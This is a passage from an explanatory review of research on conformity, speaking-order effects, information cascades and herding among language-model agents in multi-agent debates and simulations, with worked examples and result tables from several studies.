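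The third possible explanation is low confidence near the limit of what a model can do. Zhu and colleagues found that models conform more when they are less certain of their own answer. The calculation with three peers supports this behavior, and it may well explain many revisions on hard questions, but it can't explain all of them. On Ko and colleagues' questions about race and ethnicity, when the passage contained the answer, GPT-4o was right 99% of the time alone but only 52% of the time against five opponents. Stated confidence is also a poor guide to how certain a model is. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's first rounds, between 78.5% and 95.6% of the confidence scores were the maximum of 100, depending on the model.

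Instructions add to all three. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested eight models in group conversations where some agents privately disagreed with the apparent consensus. Conformity fell by 14 points on average without an instruction to fit in, and by about 3 without a statement that others supported the consensus. It persisted when both were absent, so prompts can strengthen conformity without being its only cause.

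### How far "groupthink" fits

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) defines two kinds of conformity in people. In informational conformity, they assume that others are more likely to be right, and in normative conformity, they go along with a group to gain acceptance and avoid social penalties. Groupthink, as Janis described it, depends on members valuing agreement itself. An agent that answers only one question has no friendships or reputation to protect, so informational conformity is the more natural explanation for the results of most of these experiments.

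There is also some evidence of normative conformity. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that four of six models tended to conform more when votes were public. Publicity shouldn't matter to an agent that uses its peers' answers only as evidence, since the answers are equally informative either way. The models may have learned from human writing that people tend to conform in public votes, in which case they would be reproducing that behaviour without having anything at stake.

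The agents in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* come closest to groupthink. In those groups, 80% of the agents privately opposed the position they appeared to share. When asked in private after the discussion, agents underestimated this opposition by 14 to 38 points, depending on the model, because the agents who disagreed had stayed silent.

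## Do agents defer to whoever speaks first?

Agents often move towards answers they have read, so speaking first in a sequential discussion should be an advantage, and in most experiments it is. The size of the advantage depends on the models and the task, and in some discussions it fades or doesn't appear.

### Two weak agents and a strong one

The most direct test is in *When Order Matters*, where Duofeng Xu, Bryan Hooi and Dandan Qiao changed only the speaking order. Each team had two agents running on a weaker model and one on a stronger model. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, with the strong agent either first or last, and the majority of their final answers decided the team's answer. The researchers used ten pairings of models, such as GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Flash, and about 800 questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks.

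To find out which side prevailed, Xu and colleagues also had each model answer every question alone. They counted only the questions where the weak and strong models gave different answers alone and the team adopted one of those two answers. A side's influence share is the percentage of these questions on which the team adopted that side's answer. Suppose the models disagree on 50 questions, and the team chooses the strong model's answer on 27, the weak model's on 18 and a third answer on 5. The strong agent's influence share is 27 ÷ (27 + 18) = 60%, and the weak agents' share is 40%.

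The table shows the strong agent's influence share and the team's accuracy, in percent.

| Benchmark | Influence, strong agent first | Influence, strong agent last | Accuracy, strong agent first | Accuracy, strong agent last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 82.21 | 63.15 | 75.00 | 73.90 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 74.75 | 53.63 | 60.71 | 58.59 |
| SuperGPQA (specialised subjects) | 81.06 | 45.23 | 53.95 | 49.30 |
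| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 81.35 | 73.32 | 85.45 | 83.95 |
| All four | 79.84 | 58.83 | 68.78 | 66.43 |

The strong agent's influence fell by 21 points when it spoke last. It still won most disagreements on three of the four benchmarks, so teams did not simply follow the first speaker. The drop was smallest in algebra, perhaps because agents can check a calculation more easily than a fact about a specialised subject.

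Accuracy changed much less than influence. About 45% of the questions counted towards the influence share, so a 21-point change means roughly nine more questions in every hundred ended with the strong model's answer. Only about two more in every hundred ended with a right answer. In the other cases, either both models were wrong or a gain on one question cancelled a loss on another.

The strong model scored 62.32% alone, and the teams scored higher in either order. Some of that gain may come from extra computation, since the teams had a twelve-message debate and the model alone gave a single answer.

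Speaking last puts an agent at the greatest disadvantage when it is only slightly better than its peers. On average, the strong model scored 21 points higher than the weak one when both worked alone, and at that gap the order effect was also about 21 points. Each additional point of difference between the models reduced the effect by about 0.4 points, so it would be about 17 points for models 31 points apart. Across the pairings, the effect averaged about 25 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17 for the newer Gemini 3 Flash.

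### Order or majority?

A strong agent that speaks last has already read two answers. These answers often match, because both weak agents run on the same model and the second has read the first. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of speaking order from the pressure of a majority.

One question was what determines the profile of a key, the piece of metal that locks a wheel to its shaft. Working alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right answer, the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, two agents running on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite spoke first and said it was the thickness of the key. Gemini 2.5 Flash immediately agreed, so the right answer never came up. It may have agreed because the others spoke first or because there were two of them.

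Pairing the strong agent with a single weak one and swapping their order would remove the majority. Another option is to keep three agents but script the first two to disagree with each other, so the strong agent speaks last without facing united opposition. If the strong agent's influence still fell by about 20 points, order would be the main cause.

Debates between two agents suggest that speaking order matters even without a majority. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) ran thousands of one-on-one debates on controversial topics, in which each agent tried to convince the other of an assigned position. The agent that started won 68–69% of debates with Llama 3.1 405B, 66% with GPT-OSS 120B and 58–62% with Mistral 24B. It had this advantage whichever side it argued for, so the result doesn't depend on one side having the better case.

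Part of the advantage may come from taking turns, because the second speaker gets the first chance to give in. If both agents were equally likely to give in on any turn, and debates lasted eight turns on average, the starter would win about 54% of them. The observed rates are higher. But the agents were arguing for assigned positions, so the study doesn't show how often a first speaker makes another agent abandon a right answer.

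### Simultaneous and sequential discussion

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, compared the two protocols directly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated in pairs about 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a personal conflict. The models chose among five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that nobody was. Each debate ended when the two models agreed or after four rounds.

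When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict. It did so on 3.1% of the dilemmas when paired with Claude and 0.6% when paired with Gemini, while the other two models changed theirs on 28% to 41%. When the models took turns, however, GPT-4.1 conformed more than either of the others.

When Claude spoke before GPT-4.1, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round. The two models had agreed on only 66.1% of the dilemmas when answering independently, so GPT-4.1 must have followed Claude on roughly a quarter of them. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, only 40% of debates ended in the first round. This was below their independent rate of agreement, so Claude may sometimes have moved away from GPT-4.1's verdict. A single earlier answer was enough to sway GPT-4.1, without pressure from a majority.

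Sachdeva and van Nuenen also estimated the factor by which a model's odds of choosing a verdict change when that verdict was given earlier in the same round, and when it was the model's own previous verdict.

| Model | Another model's verdict, same round | Its own previous verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.20 | 8.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.21 | 2.76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.03 | 4.39 |

Suppose GPT-4.1 would otherwise have a 20% chance of choosing a particular verdict, or odds of 0.25. If the other model has just chosen it, the odds rise to 0.25 × 9.2 = 2.3, or a chance of about 70%. Claude's chance would hardly change.

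GPT-4.1 thus tends to follow others until it has given a verdict, and then to keep that verdict. This would give the first speaker an advantage even if models paid no special attention to the first message, because only the first speaker settles on an answer before reading anyone else's. The pattern also fits Qu and colleagues' suggestion that a model relies on its own earlier reasoning.

Not every model followed earlier speakers. Claude barely did, and DeepSeek-V3.2's odds of choosing a verdict roughly halved when an earlier speaker had chosen it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once and note that newer models, which reason before answering, may behave differently. The dilemmas also have no agreed right answers, so the study can't show which protocol leads to better judgements.

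### Why the last answer can also have an advantage

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found what looks like the opposite effect. In their simultaneous protocol, each of ten agents answered a question alone, then read a list of all the answers and updated its own. Putting the correct answers at the end of the list improved accuracy on logic puzzles from 41.2% to 64.0% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 87.2% to 90.4% for GPT-4o-mini. It made no difference for qwen-plus, which already scored 94.0%.

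They also tested how many later answers it takes to reverse an outcome. They started the list with 40 answers on one side and gradually added opposing answers after them. About 20 opposing answers were enough to change the outcome half the time, whether those answers were right or wrong. This test used only a few questions and two small Qwen models.

The two findings are compatible because "last" means different things. In a simultaneous protocol, the agents all write their answers before reading any of the others, so the last answer is the one nearest the end of the text. In a sequential discussion, the first speaker can change what the later ones write.

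Both effects may operate in the same debate. When the strong agent in the experiment by Xu and colleagues spoke last, its message was the latest text that the weak agents read at the start of the next round. If models give extra weight to late text, speaking last helped the strong agent, and the advantage of speaking first would otherwise have been larger than 21 points.

Putting correct answers last requires knowing which ones are correct, so it isn't a practical method. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried ordering the answers so that the one that agreed most with the others came last. This raised accuracy by at most 9.6 points and often by only one or two. It could also make a wrong majority more persuasive.

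### Does an early lead last?

The advantage of speaking first can disappear as a discussion goes on. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had Republican, Democratic and neutral agents, all running on Llama 3.2, debate political questions in all six possible speaking orders. Another model rated each agent's attitude from 1 to 7 after every turn. Speaking order significantly affected attitudes to abortion, climate change and gun violence. At the start, all three agents leaned further right if the Republican spoke first and further left if the Democrat did. By the closing statements, after ten rounds, attitudes were much the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

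The order effect may have persisted in the debates by Xu and colleagues because an agent answering a science question has no position to return to once it has abandoned its own answer, whereas the political agents had personas in their instructions. Llama's political leanings may have played a part too, since the Republican agents generally drifted towards Democratic positions. The debates by Xu and colleagues were also shorter, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because agreement and accuracy in a pilot had mostly stopped changing by the fourth round.

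Speaking first brought no measurable benefit in another task, the scheduling benchmark *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Five assistants with private calendars arrange a series of meetings while trying to move as few existing commitments as possible. Compared with the best possible schedule, first speakers averaged 1.84 units of avoidable disruption and later speakers 1.86, a difference that is not statistically significant. The seven models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than most of the models in the other experiments.

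This result counts against the idea that first speakers can get the outcome they want, but it doesn't rule out deference. Agents could accept the first speaker's proposed time even if it wasn't especially convenient for the first speaker. Speaking first also had a disadvantage, which was that it revealed more private information. After subtracting a fixed allowance for necessary communication, the other agents learned the equivalent of 4.71 calendar slots about a first speaker and 3.78 about a later one.

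Early answers can also have a lasting effect if agents see only a summary of them. In *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 100 agents rate the same film from 1 to 10, one after another. They varied whether an agent saw the average of the earlier ratings and whether it had a persona, such as an occupation and interests. The table summarises the results for GPT-4o-mini and a small Mistral model.

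| | Average hidden | Average visible |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | Almost uniformly positive ratings | Ratings stay close to the early ones |
| Persona | Varied ratings with no trend | The majority grows and the minority shrinks |

Without personas, the visible average rating could override a model's usual preference. GPT-4o-mini tended to rate films positively when it saw no earlier ratings, but after one film got a negative start, its agents rated that film negatively throughout. With personas, opinions varied at first, but whichever side gained a small early lead became increasingly dominant.

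The "spiral of silence" theory holds that people with unpopular opinions keep quiet for fear of isolation, which makes the majority look even larger. The agents in this experiment each had to give a rating and couldn't keep quiet, so Zhong and colleagues observed a spiral of conformity instead. This spiral also doesn't depend on the first speaker alone. After 50 ratings, the first makes up only 2% of the average, so it keeps its influence only if later agents have moved towards it.

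### Making the strong agent less agreeable

Xu and colleagues changed the agents' instructions to try to restore the strong agent's influence when it speaks last. To make an agent less agreeable, they told it to challenge flaws in others' reasoning and resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. To make it more agreeable, they told it to accommodate others and favour compromise. The table shows the changes in percentage points compared with teams without these instructions.

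| Instructions | Strong agent's influence | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.55 | +1.64 |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.07 | −5.13 |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.76 | −0.02 |
| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.84 | −2.42 |
| Strong agent less agreeable, weak agents more agreeable | +12.60 | +0.80 |

For example, in the debate about the key, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its answer when given the less agreeable instructions and argued that the key's thickness follows from the shaft's diameter. Both weak agents switched to the right answer in the next round.

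Giving the strong agent more influence did not always make the team more accurate. The last row of the table has the largest gain in influence, but only half the accuracy gain of the first row. If the strong agent always prevailed, the team would repeat the strong model's answers and score about 62%, four points lower than it scored without any special instructions. The weak agents must therefore contribute something useful to the debate, and they may contribute less when their instructions tell them to accommodate others. The evidence for this explanation is limited, however, because the two rows differ in accuracy by less than a point.

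Some of the smaller effects may come from adding a personality prompt, whatever trait it describes. The strong agent's influence rose by 3.92 points when the weak agents' prompts made them extraverted and by 3.94 when the prompts made them reserved, about as much as when they were agreeable. The effect of making the strong agent less agreeable is too large to explain this way. It is also unsurprising, since the prompt comes close to ordering the agent not to change its answer. A shorter prompt that only named the trait shifted influence in the same direction, but the researchers tested it on just one pair of models.

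Letting the strong agent speak first worked slightly better than making it less agreeable and letting it speak last (68.78% against 68.08%), and required no special prompt. Both approaches require the designer to know which agent is strongest.

### Is there a stable hierarchy?

*Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that agents followed a fixed ranking, with each deferring to more capable ones, only under certain conditions. Smaller models deferred to larger ones most of the time, but larger models deferred to smaller ones more often when the researchers rotated the answers. Groups of identical models had no consistent hierarchy, and changing the system prompts could change who deferred.

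Speaking order can change which of two models wins a disagreement. On SuperGPQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 80% of its disagreements with two Flash-Lite agents when it spoke first, but 22% when it spoke last.

A third agent can also change the outcome. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had their three models discuss the dilemmas in turn. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude third, over 70% of the discussions ended with GPT-4.1's favourite verdict, that the writer was not at fault. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Tests with two agents may therefore not predict whose verdict will prevail in a larger group.

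## How does an early lead grow into a cascade?

An early speaker's influence may stop with the next agent or spread through the whole group. In the economists' model of an information cascade, this influence spreads even if every agent reasons correctly, because later agents soon stop learning from new choices. In experiments with large populations of language-model agents, early choices have similar effects, although the agents don't follow the economists' model exactly.

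### Why the third agent ignores its own evidence

Suppose agents decide one after another whether a road is open or closed, and both are equally likely at first. Each agent has a private report that is right with probability 0.7. It can see what earlier agents chose, but not their reports. An agent that finds both answers equally likely flips a coin. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) introduces the theory with a model of this kind.

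The first agent follows its report, so the second can work out what that report was. The second agent makes the same choice if its own report agrees. If not, the two reports cancel out and it flips a coin.

Now suppose the first two agents have chosen "open" and the third agent's report says "closed". The first choice reveals a report of "open". The second choice is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin flip. After a first choice of "open", the second agent makes the same choice with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 if the road is open, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 if it is closed. With the third agent's own report included, the odds that the road is open are

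(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.85 ÷ 0.65) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 1.31

This is a probability of about 57%, so the third agent should choose "open" whatever its report says. The fourth agent knows this, so it learns nothing from the third agent's choice and faces the same calculation. The same is true of every later agent, so a hundred matching choices contain no more evidence than the first two.

The table shows what can happen after two agents have chosen.

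| First two choices | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both right (correct cascade) | 0.7 × 0.85 | 0.595 |
| Both wrong (wrong cascade) | 0.3 × 0.65 | 0.195 |
| Different (no cascade yet) | 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.35 | 0.21 |

When the first two choices differ, the two agents' reports must have differed too, so the reports cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first. This repeats until a pair of choices matches and starts a cascade. The probability that the cascade is wrong is 0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%, only a little better than the 30% error rate of an agent that relies on its own report. A majority vote of 15 independent agents would be wrong only about 5% of the time.

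The outcome depends on the order in which the reports arrive. If the first four are "open", "open", "closed", "closed", every agent chooses "open", but if the same four arrive in the opposite order, every agent chooses "closed".

A first agent that is slightly more accurate than the others can make the group less accurate. If its report is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, the second agent should copy it even when their reports disagree. All later agents then do the same, and the group is right 71% of the time instead of 75%. A first agent that is right more than about 75% of the time improves the result, so the model is consistent with the finding that teams did slightly better when a much stronger agent spoke first. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, which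 reduces the influence of senior judges on junior ones.

The chance of a wrong cascade would also fall, from 25% to about 16%, if undecided agents always followed their own reports instead of flipping a coin. Two matching choices would then reveal two matching reports.

A cascade is also easy to break because it is based on so little evidence. Suppose everyone is choosing "open" and a new public report, as reliable as the private ones, indicates "closed". The next agent will choose "closed" if its own report also indicates "closed". A wrong cascade would eventually become very unlikely if agents could read one another's reports and not just see their choices.

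Language-model agents exchange text, so they can share their reports. The theory therefore applies most directly when they see only votes, ratings or counts, or when they state conclusions without the evidence, as they often do in hidden-profile tasks.

### Do model agents ignore private evidence?

*Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024) proves that a sequence of agents will form an information cascade in finite time if each agent combines a language model with an explicit rule for updating probabilities and choosing the best action. The proof doesn't establish that agents without such a rule behave this way.

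Ordinary agents may rely more on their own information. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had models take part in classic experiments on herding in investment. The models relied mainly on private information and herded less than people did. Explicitly instructing them to maximise profit could make them herd when herding was the best strategy. In the road example, an agent that herded less would be slightly less likely to be right, but its choice would give later agents new information.

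The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) contrasts this result with the opposite finding from the Fin-Bias study, in which models copied analysts' ratings that the researchers had placed in their context. The settings differ, and the survey found no test of which behaviour prevails when agents trade in live markets.

### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

Measuring how much an early lead matters requires starting the same process several times from zero, because in a single run the most popular option might have won anyway. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* with 14,341 people, who could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download them. Some participants saw how often earlier participants in their own group, or "world", had downloaded each song, while others saw no counts. The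 counts made the songs' success more unequal and less predictable. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

In a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), participants saw inverted popularity counts, so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) recreates the 2006 Music Lab experiment with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. The 48 songs were newly made with a song generator, so they could not have been in the models' training data, and the agents received only titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It chose four songs from the list of titles, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The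 program then updated the counts and called the next agent.

Each world contained agents running on only one model. For every model, the researchers created 17 worlds of three kinds.

| Kind of world | Worlds per model | Agents in each | Earlier recommendations | Order of titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Hidden | Random |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Visible | Random |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Visible | Most recommended first |

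In the influence worlds, each agent saw the counts both when choosing four titles and when judging the lyrics, so popularity could affect it twice. A song that nobody chose to read could not gain recommendations.

### Divergence and unpredictability

Hashemi and colleagues started from each song's market share, its percentage of all recommendations in a world. They treated its share in the independent world as its intrinsic appeal to that model. Their first measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, shows how far the shares in an influence world depart from those in the independent world. For each song, one calculates

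share in the influence world × ln(share in the influence world ÷ share in the independent world)

and then adds up the results. (The researchers first added half a recommendation to every song's count, to avoid dividing by zero.)

Suppose there are only two songs, and each has a 50% share in the independent world. If the first song has a 90% share in an influence world, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. If the shares had stayed at 50%, the divergence would be zero.

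The second measure, unpredictability, compares influence worlds with one another. It is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds, taken over all pairs of worlds and all songs. If the first song gets 90% in both worlds, unpredictability is zero. If the first song gets 90% in one world and the second song gets 90% in the other, it is 0.8. The divergence is 0.37 in all of these worlds, so divergence alone can't show whether popularity always amplifies the same preference or boosts whichever song happens to get ahead.

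### What the agents did

Seeing the counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models. On average, divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people under strong influence, while GPT-5 came close to the human figure. Ordering the titles by popularity increased divergence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6.

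The songs that succeeded also varied from world to world. Under strong influence, a song's market share differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two worlds, more than the average song's share of 2.1%. When the researchers split the independent world into two random halves, the difference was 0.3 points.

Hashemi and colleagues measured the effect of the earliest choices by comparing each song's share among the first 30 agents in each influence world with its share among all later agents. The table gives the correlations between early share and later popularity, and between intrinsic appeal and popularity in the influence worlds as a whole.

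| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4o | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.673 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |
| Reasoning models (5) | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
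| Non-reasoning models (8) | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |

The choices of the first 30 agents predicted popularity better than intrinsic appeal did for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence. For people, this was true only under strong influence.

The high correlations for the first 30 agents do not by themselves show that later agents copied them. Agents running on the same model have similar tastes, so the first 30 would partly predict the rest even if no agent saw any counts. The same calculation in the independent world would show how much of the correlation comes from shared taste. For GPT-5, whose results stayed close to its independent preferences, shared taste may account for most of the correlation. Gemma 3 4B is a much clearer case of copying, since under strong influence its later agents reproduced the early ranking almost perfectly and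 intrinsic appeal hardly mattered.

Intrinsic appeal still correlated positively with popularity for every model, so the agents' own judgement generally kept some influence, unlike in the economists' cascade. "Cumulative advantage", the tendency of an early lead to attract more support, describes the result more accurately.

More capable models were less susceptible. The rank correlation between a model's divergence and its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second narrowly missed statistical significance. Non-reasoning models diverged about three times as far as reasoning models under strong influence, and were almost twice as unpredictable. But the reasoning models had much higher capability scores on average, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning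 from that of general capability. Newer models may herd less if the trend continues, but this extrapolates from a simple task and 13 models, the most capable of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The main pattern held when two details of the design were changed. Reducing the randomness of the non-reasoning models' answers did not reduce their divergence. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four cut average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75, so the four-song limit explained part of the effect, but worlds with visible counts were still much less predictable than independent ones.

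### Do the cascades correct themselves?

A wrong cascade does less damage if later agents undo it. To test whether this happens, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's ranking of the songs with the independent ranking. If the later half matches the independent ranking better than the earlier half does, the world is correcting itself.

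In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the ranking moved closer to the independent ranking. The average correlation between the two rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. Some of the model worlds moved closer to the independent ranking and others moved away, and their average change under strong influence was close to zero. Some of these worlds might have recovered if more than 720 agents had taken part.

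Correction here means returning to what agents preferred without seeing the counts, which isn't necessarily better. Agents in the independent world chose which lyrics to read from the titles alone, so a good song with a dull title would have done badly there. A recommendation count shows that earlier agents read the lyrics and liked them, so it is sensible to use it. Unpredictability across parallel worlds is therefore better evidence of a problem than divergence from the independent world, because worlds that favour different songs can't all have found the best ones.

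### Limits of the human comparison

The comparison with people is rough because the two experiments differed in many ways. People heard real songs by unknown bands, chose how many to play and decided which to download, whereas agents read generated lyrics, always assessed four songs and made recommendations. In the weak-influence condition, people saw the songs in a grid, while agents saw a list. Lyrics may also give a model less to judge than a recording gives a listener, which would have given agents more reason to rely on the counts.

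People also tend to choose songs near the top of a list, even when the order is random, but most of the models showed little such preference. Under strong influence, the popular songs were at the top, so some of the apparent herding among people may be a habit of choosing the first items. The researchers therefore think their strong-influence figures understate the difference between people and models. That may be wrong if seeing the counts makes agents pay more attention to the top of the list. Listing the least popular songs first would help to separate the two effects.

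The models were more susceptible than people on only some measures. Visible counts made the songs' success more unequal for both models and people, but the average increase was smaller for reasoning models than for people. Under strong influence, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were also slightly more predictable than people. Hashemi and colleagues call the human figures a qualitative benchmark and say a matched experiment with people is needed. The comparisons between models are more reliable because all 13 had the same songs and instructions.

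### When an early lead dies out

An early lead doesn't always spread. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B. A few agents began by sharing a political post. Each of the others learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, then decided whether to share it too. An agent that declined decided again whenever more of those accounts shared the post.

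The content of a post could determine whether it spread. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post supporting the right to own a gun, the agent shared it with probability 0.82. For two posts about migration and one about defunding the police, the probability was at most 0.23. In a sparse network, where agents had two contacts on average, the gun post reached about 73% of agents when 1.6% shared it at the start. The other three posts had no such tipping point in that network, and their final reach grew gradually with the number of initial sharers. A small lead can spread widely in a sparse network only if one contact's sharing is often enough to persuade an agent to share.

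Whether an agent shared a post depended on how many contacts it had, as well as on the proportion of them that had shared it. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had done so. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Testing one agent with ten scripted peers could therefore give a misleading picture of how an agent behaves when it sees a hundred.

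Baumann and Starnini measured these probabilities by querying single agents, then used them to accurately predict the outcomes of the full simulations. This worked partly because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. Baumann and Starnini also prompted the agents to maximise engagement, so an agent that shared a popular post was following its instructions and may not have agreed with the post.

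### Do a few agents come to dominate a working group?

The agents in these experiments saw counts and never exchanged arguments. In a group working together on a task, an early lead can instead mean that one agent's idea attracts most of the others' attention. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) looked for this in more than 1.5 million interactions from about 98,000 runs. Groups of 8 to 512 agents answered questions, solved reasoning problems, fixed code and made plans. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, usually GPT-4o-mini.

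The researchers divided each discussion into claims, such as a proposed solution or a criticism. They then recorded when agents revised a claim, contradicted it, merged it with others or delegated part of the work. They call a claim and everything that grew out of it a cascade. Most cascades stayed small, but a few became very large, and the largest contained 1,320 interactions. This meaning of "cascade" differs from the economists', because the agents in such a cascade may disagree and use all the information they have.

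Venkatesh and Cui explain the large cascades by preferential attachment, the tendency of things that already have many connections to attract more. In their model, the probability that an agent works on a particular claim next is

(the claim's activity so far)^β ÷ (the sum of the same quantity for all claims)

where β measures how strongly past activity attracts more. If β is 0, every claim has the same chance. If β is 1, a claim with twice the activity is twice as likely to be chosen.

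Suppose one claim has had 16 responses and another has had one. With β at 1, the busier claim has a 94% chance of getting the next response. The researchers estimated a β of 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini, which lowers that chance to 61% (16^0.16 ≈ 1.56, and 1.56 ÷ 2.56 ≈ 0.61). This advantage is fairly weak, but it can add up over many choices.

Activity also became more concentrated as groups grew. The most active tenth of agents accounted for 21% of the activity in groups of 32 and 29% in groups of 512. The researchers call the most active agents "intellectual elites", but even in the largest groups the other nine tenths accounted for most of the activity.

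A good claim may also attract many responses because agents keep finding it useful, which would look like preferential attachment. The Music Lab design avoids this problem by repeating the process from zero. With agents, an experimenter could give randomly chosen claims a few extra responses at the start and see whether they attract more later.

### A remedy for too many branches

In large cascades, agents also opened new lines of reasoning faster than they merged them, which may be more harmful than concentration. Merging made up 19% of interactions in median-sized cascades but only 8% in the largest 1%, while delegation rose from 30% to 45% and contradiction from 21% to 34%. Groups did best at moderate activity, and 68% of the most intense runs failed. These figures don't show that disagreement caused the failures, though, because difficult tasks probably produce more of both.

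The proposed remedy, Deficit-Triggered Integration, is a program that monitors each cascade for this imbalance. After every interaction it calculates

a × (number of interactions since the last forced merge)^b − (number of merges in that time)

The constants a and b come from records of ordinary runs. The first term estimates how much unresolved disagreement has built up, and the second measures how much merging has taken place. When the result passes a threshold, the program collects the latest claim from each branch and has them combined into one. It then shares the combined claim with the agents, resets its counts and lets the discussion continue.

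The remedy raised success rates by 2% to 12% relative to ordinary runs. A 12% gain would raise a success rate from 45% to about 50%. Gains were largest for planning tasks in densely connected groups, where the imbalance was worst, and smallest for question answering in a chain, where each agent communicates only with its neighbours. This pattern supports the researchers' explanation.

The remedy also reduced the busiest agents' share of activity, but that doesn't show that their prominence had been hurting the groups' results. The program gave agents a shared summary and used extra computation to produce it, and either could have improved the results. A summary alone had helped groups in the hidden-profile experiments by Li and colleagues. A better test would provide summaries equally often but at random times, to see whether it matters that the program waits for an imbalance.

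### Why concentration need not be harmful

Venkatesh and Cui's own results suggest that concentration is not harmful in itself, because groups with more of it did not tend to do worse. The table gives their figures for GPT-4o-mini under four arrangements of who can communicate with whom.

| Arrangement | Activity from the busiest tenth (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 17 | 43 |
| Hierarchy | 21 | 53 |
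| Star | 32 | 47 |
| Fully connected | 32 | 48 |

The chain had the least concentration and the lowest success rate. The hierarchy had the highest success rate and less concentration than the star or the fully connected group. Some of the concentration may also come directly from the arrangement, because a star routes messages through one central agent.

Across models, more concentrated activity went with more success. The busiest tenth of agents accounted for 25% of the activity in GPT-4o-mini groups, which solved 48% of their tasks, and for 14% in Qwen 2.5 7B groups, which solved 27%. GPT-4o-mini is also the more capable model, so the comparison doesn't show that concentration helps. Still, high concentration can't be treated as a sign of failure.

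The measure also counts how much agents do, not whether others defer to them. An agent may be busy because it combines everyone else's work, or because the others keep correcting it. In the museum example, B would dominate the group even with a single message if that message made A and C give up their own answers. To demonstrate harmful dominance, researchers would have to show that a prominent agent's claim displaced a better one that another agent already had, or kept another agent from contributing a fact the group needed.

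## What changes in populations of hundreds or thousands?

A thousand agents can't all read one another's arguments. Researchers studying populations of this size usually reduce the task to a choice between a few words or opinions, with no right answer. In these experiments, adding agents can make the group's choice more predictable, but it can also stop the group from ever agreeing. The outcome depends partly on how much of the group each agent sees.

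### The naming game

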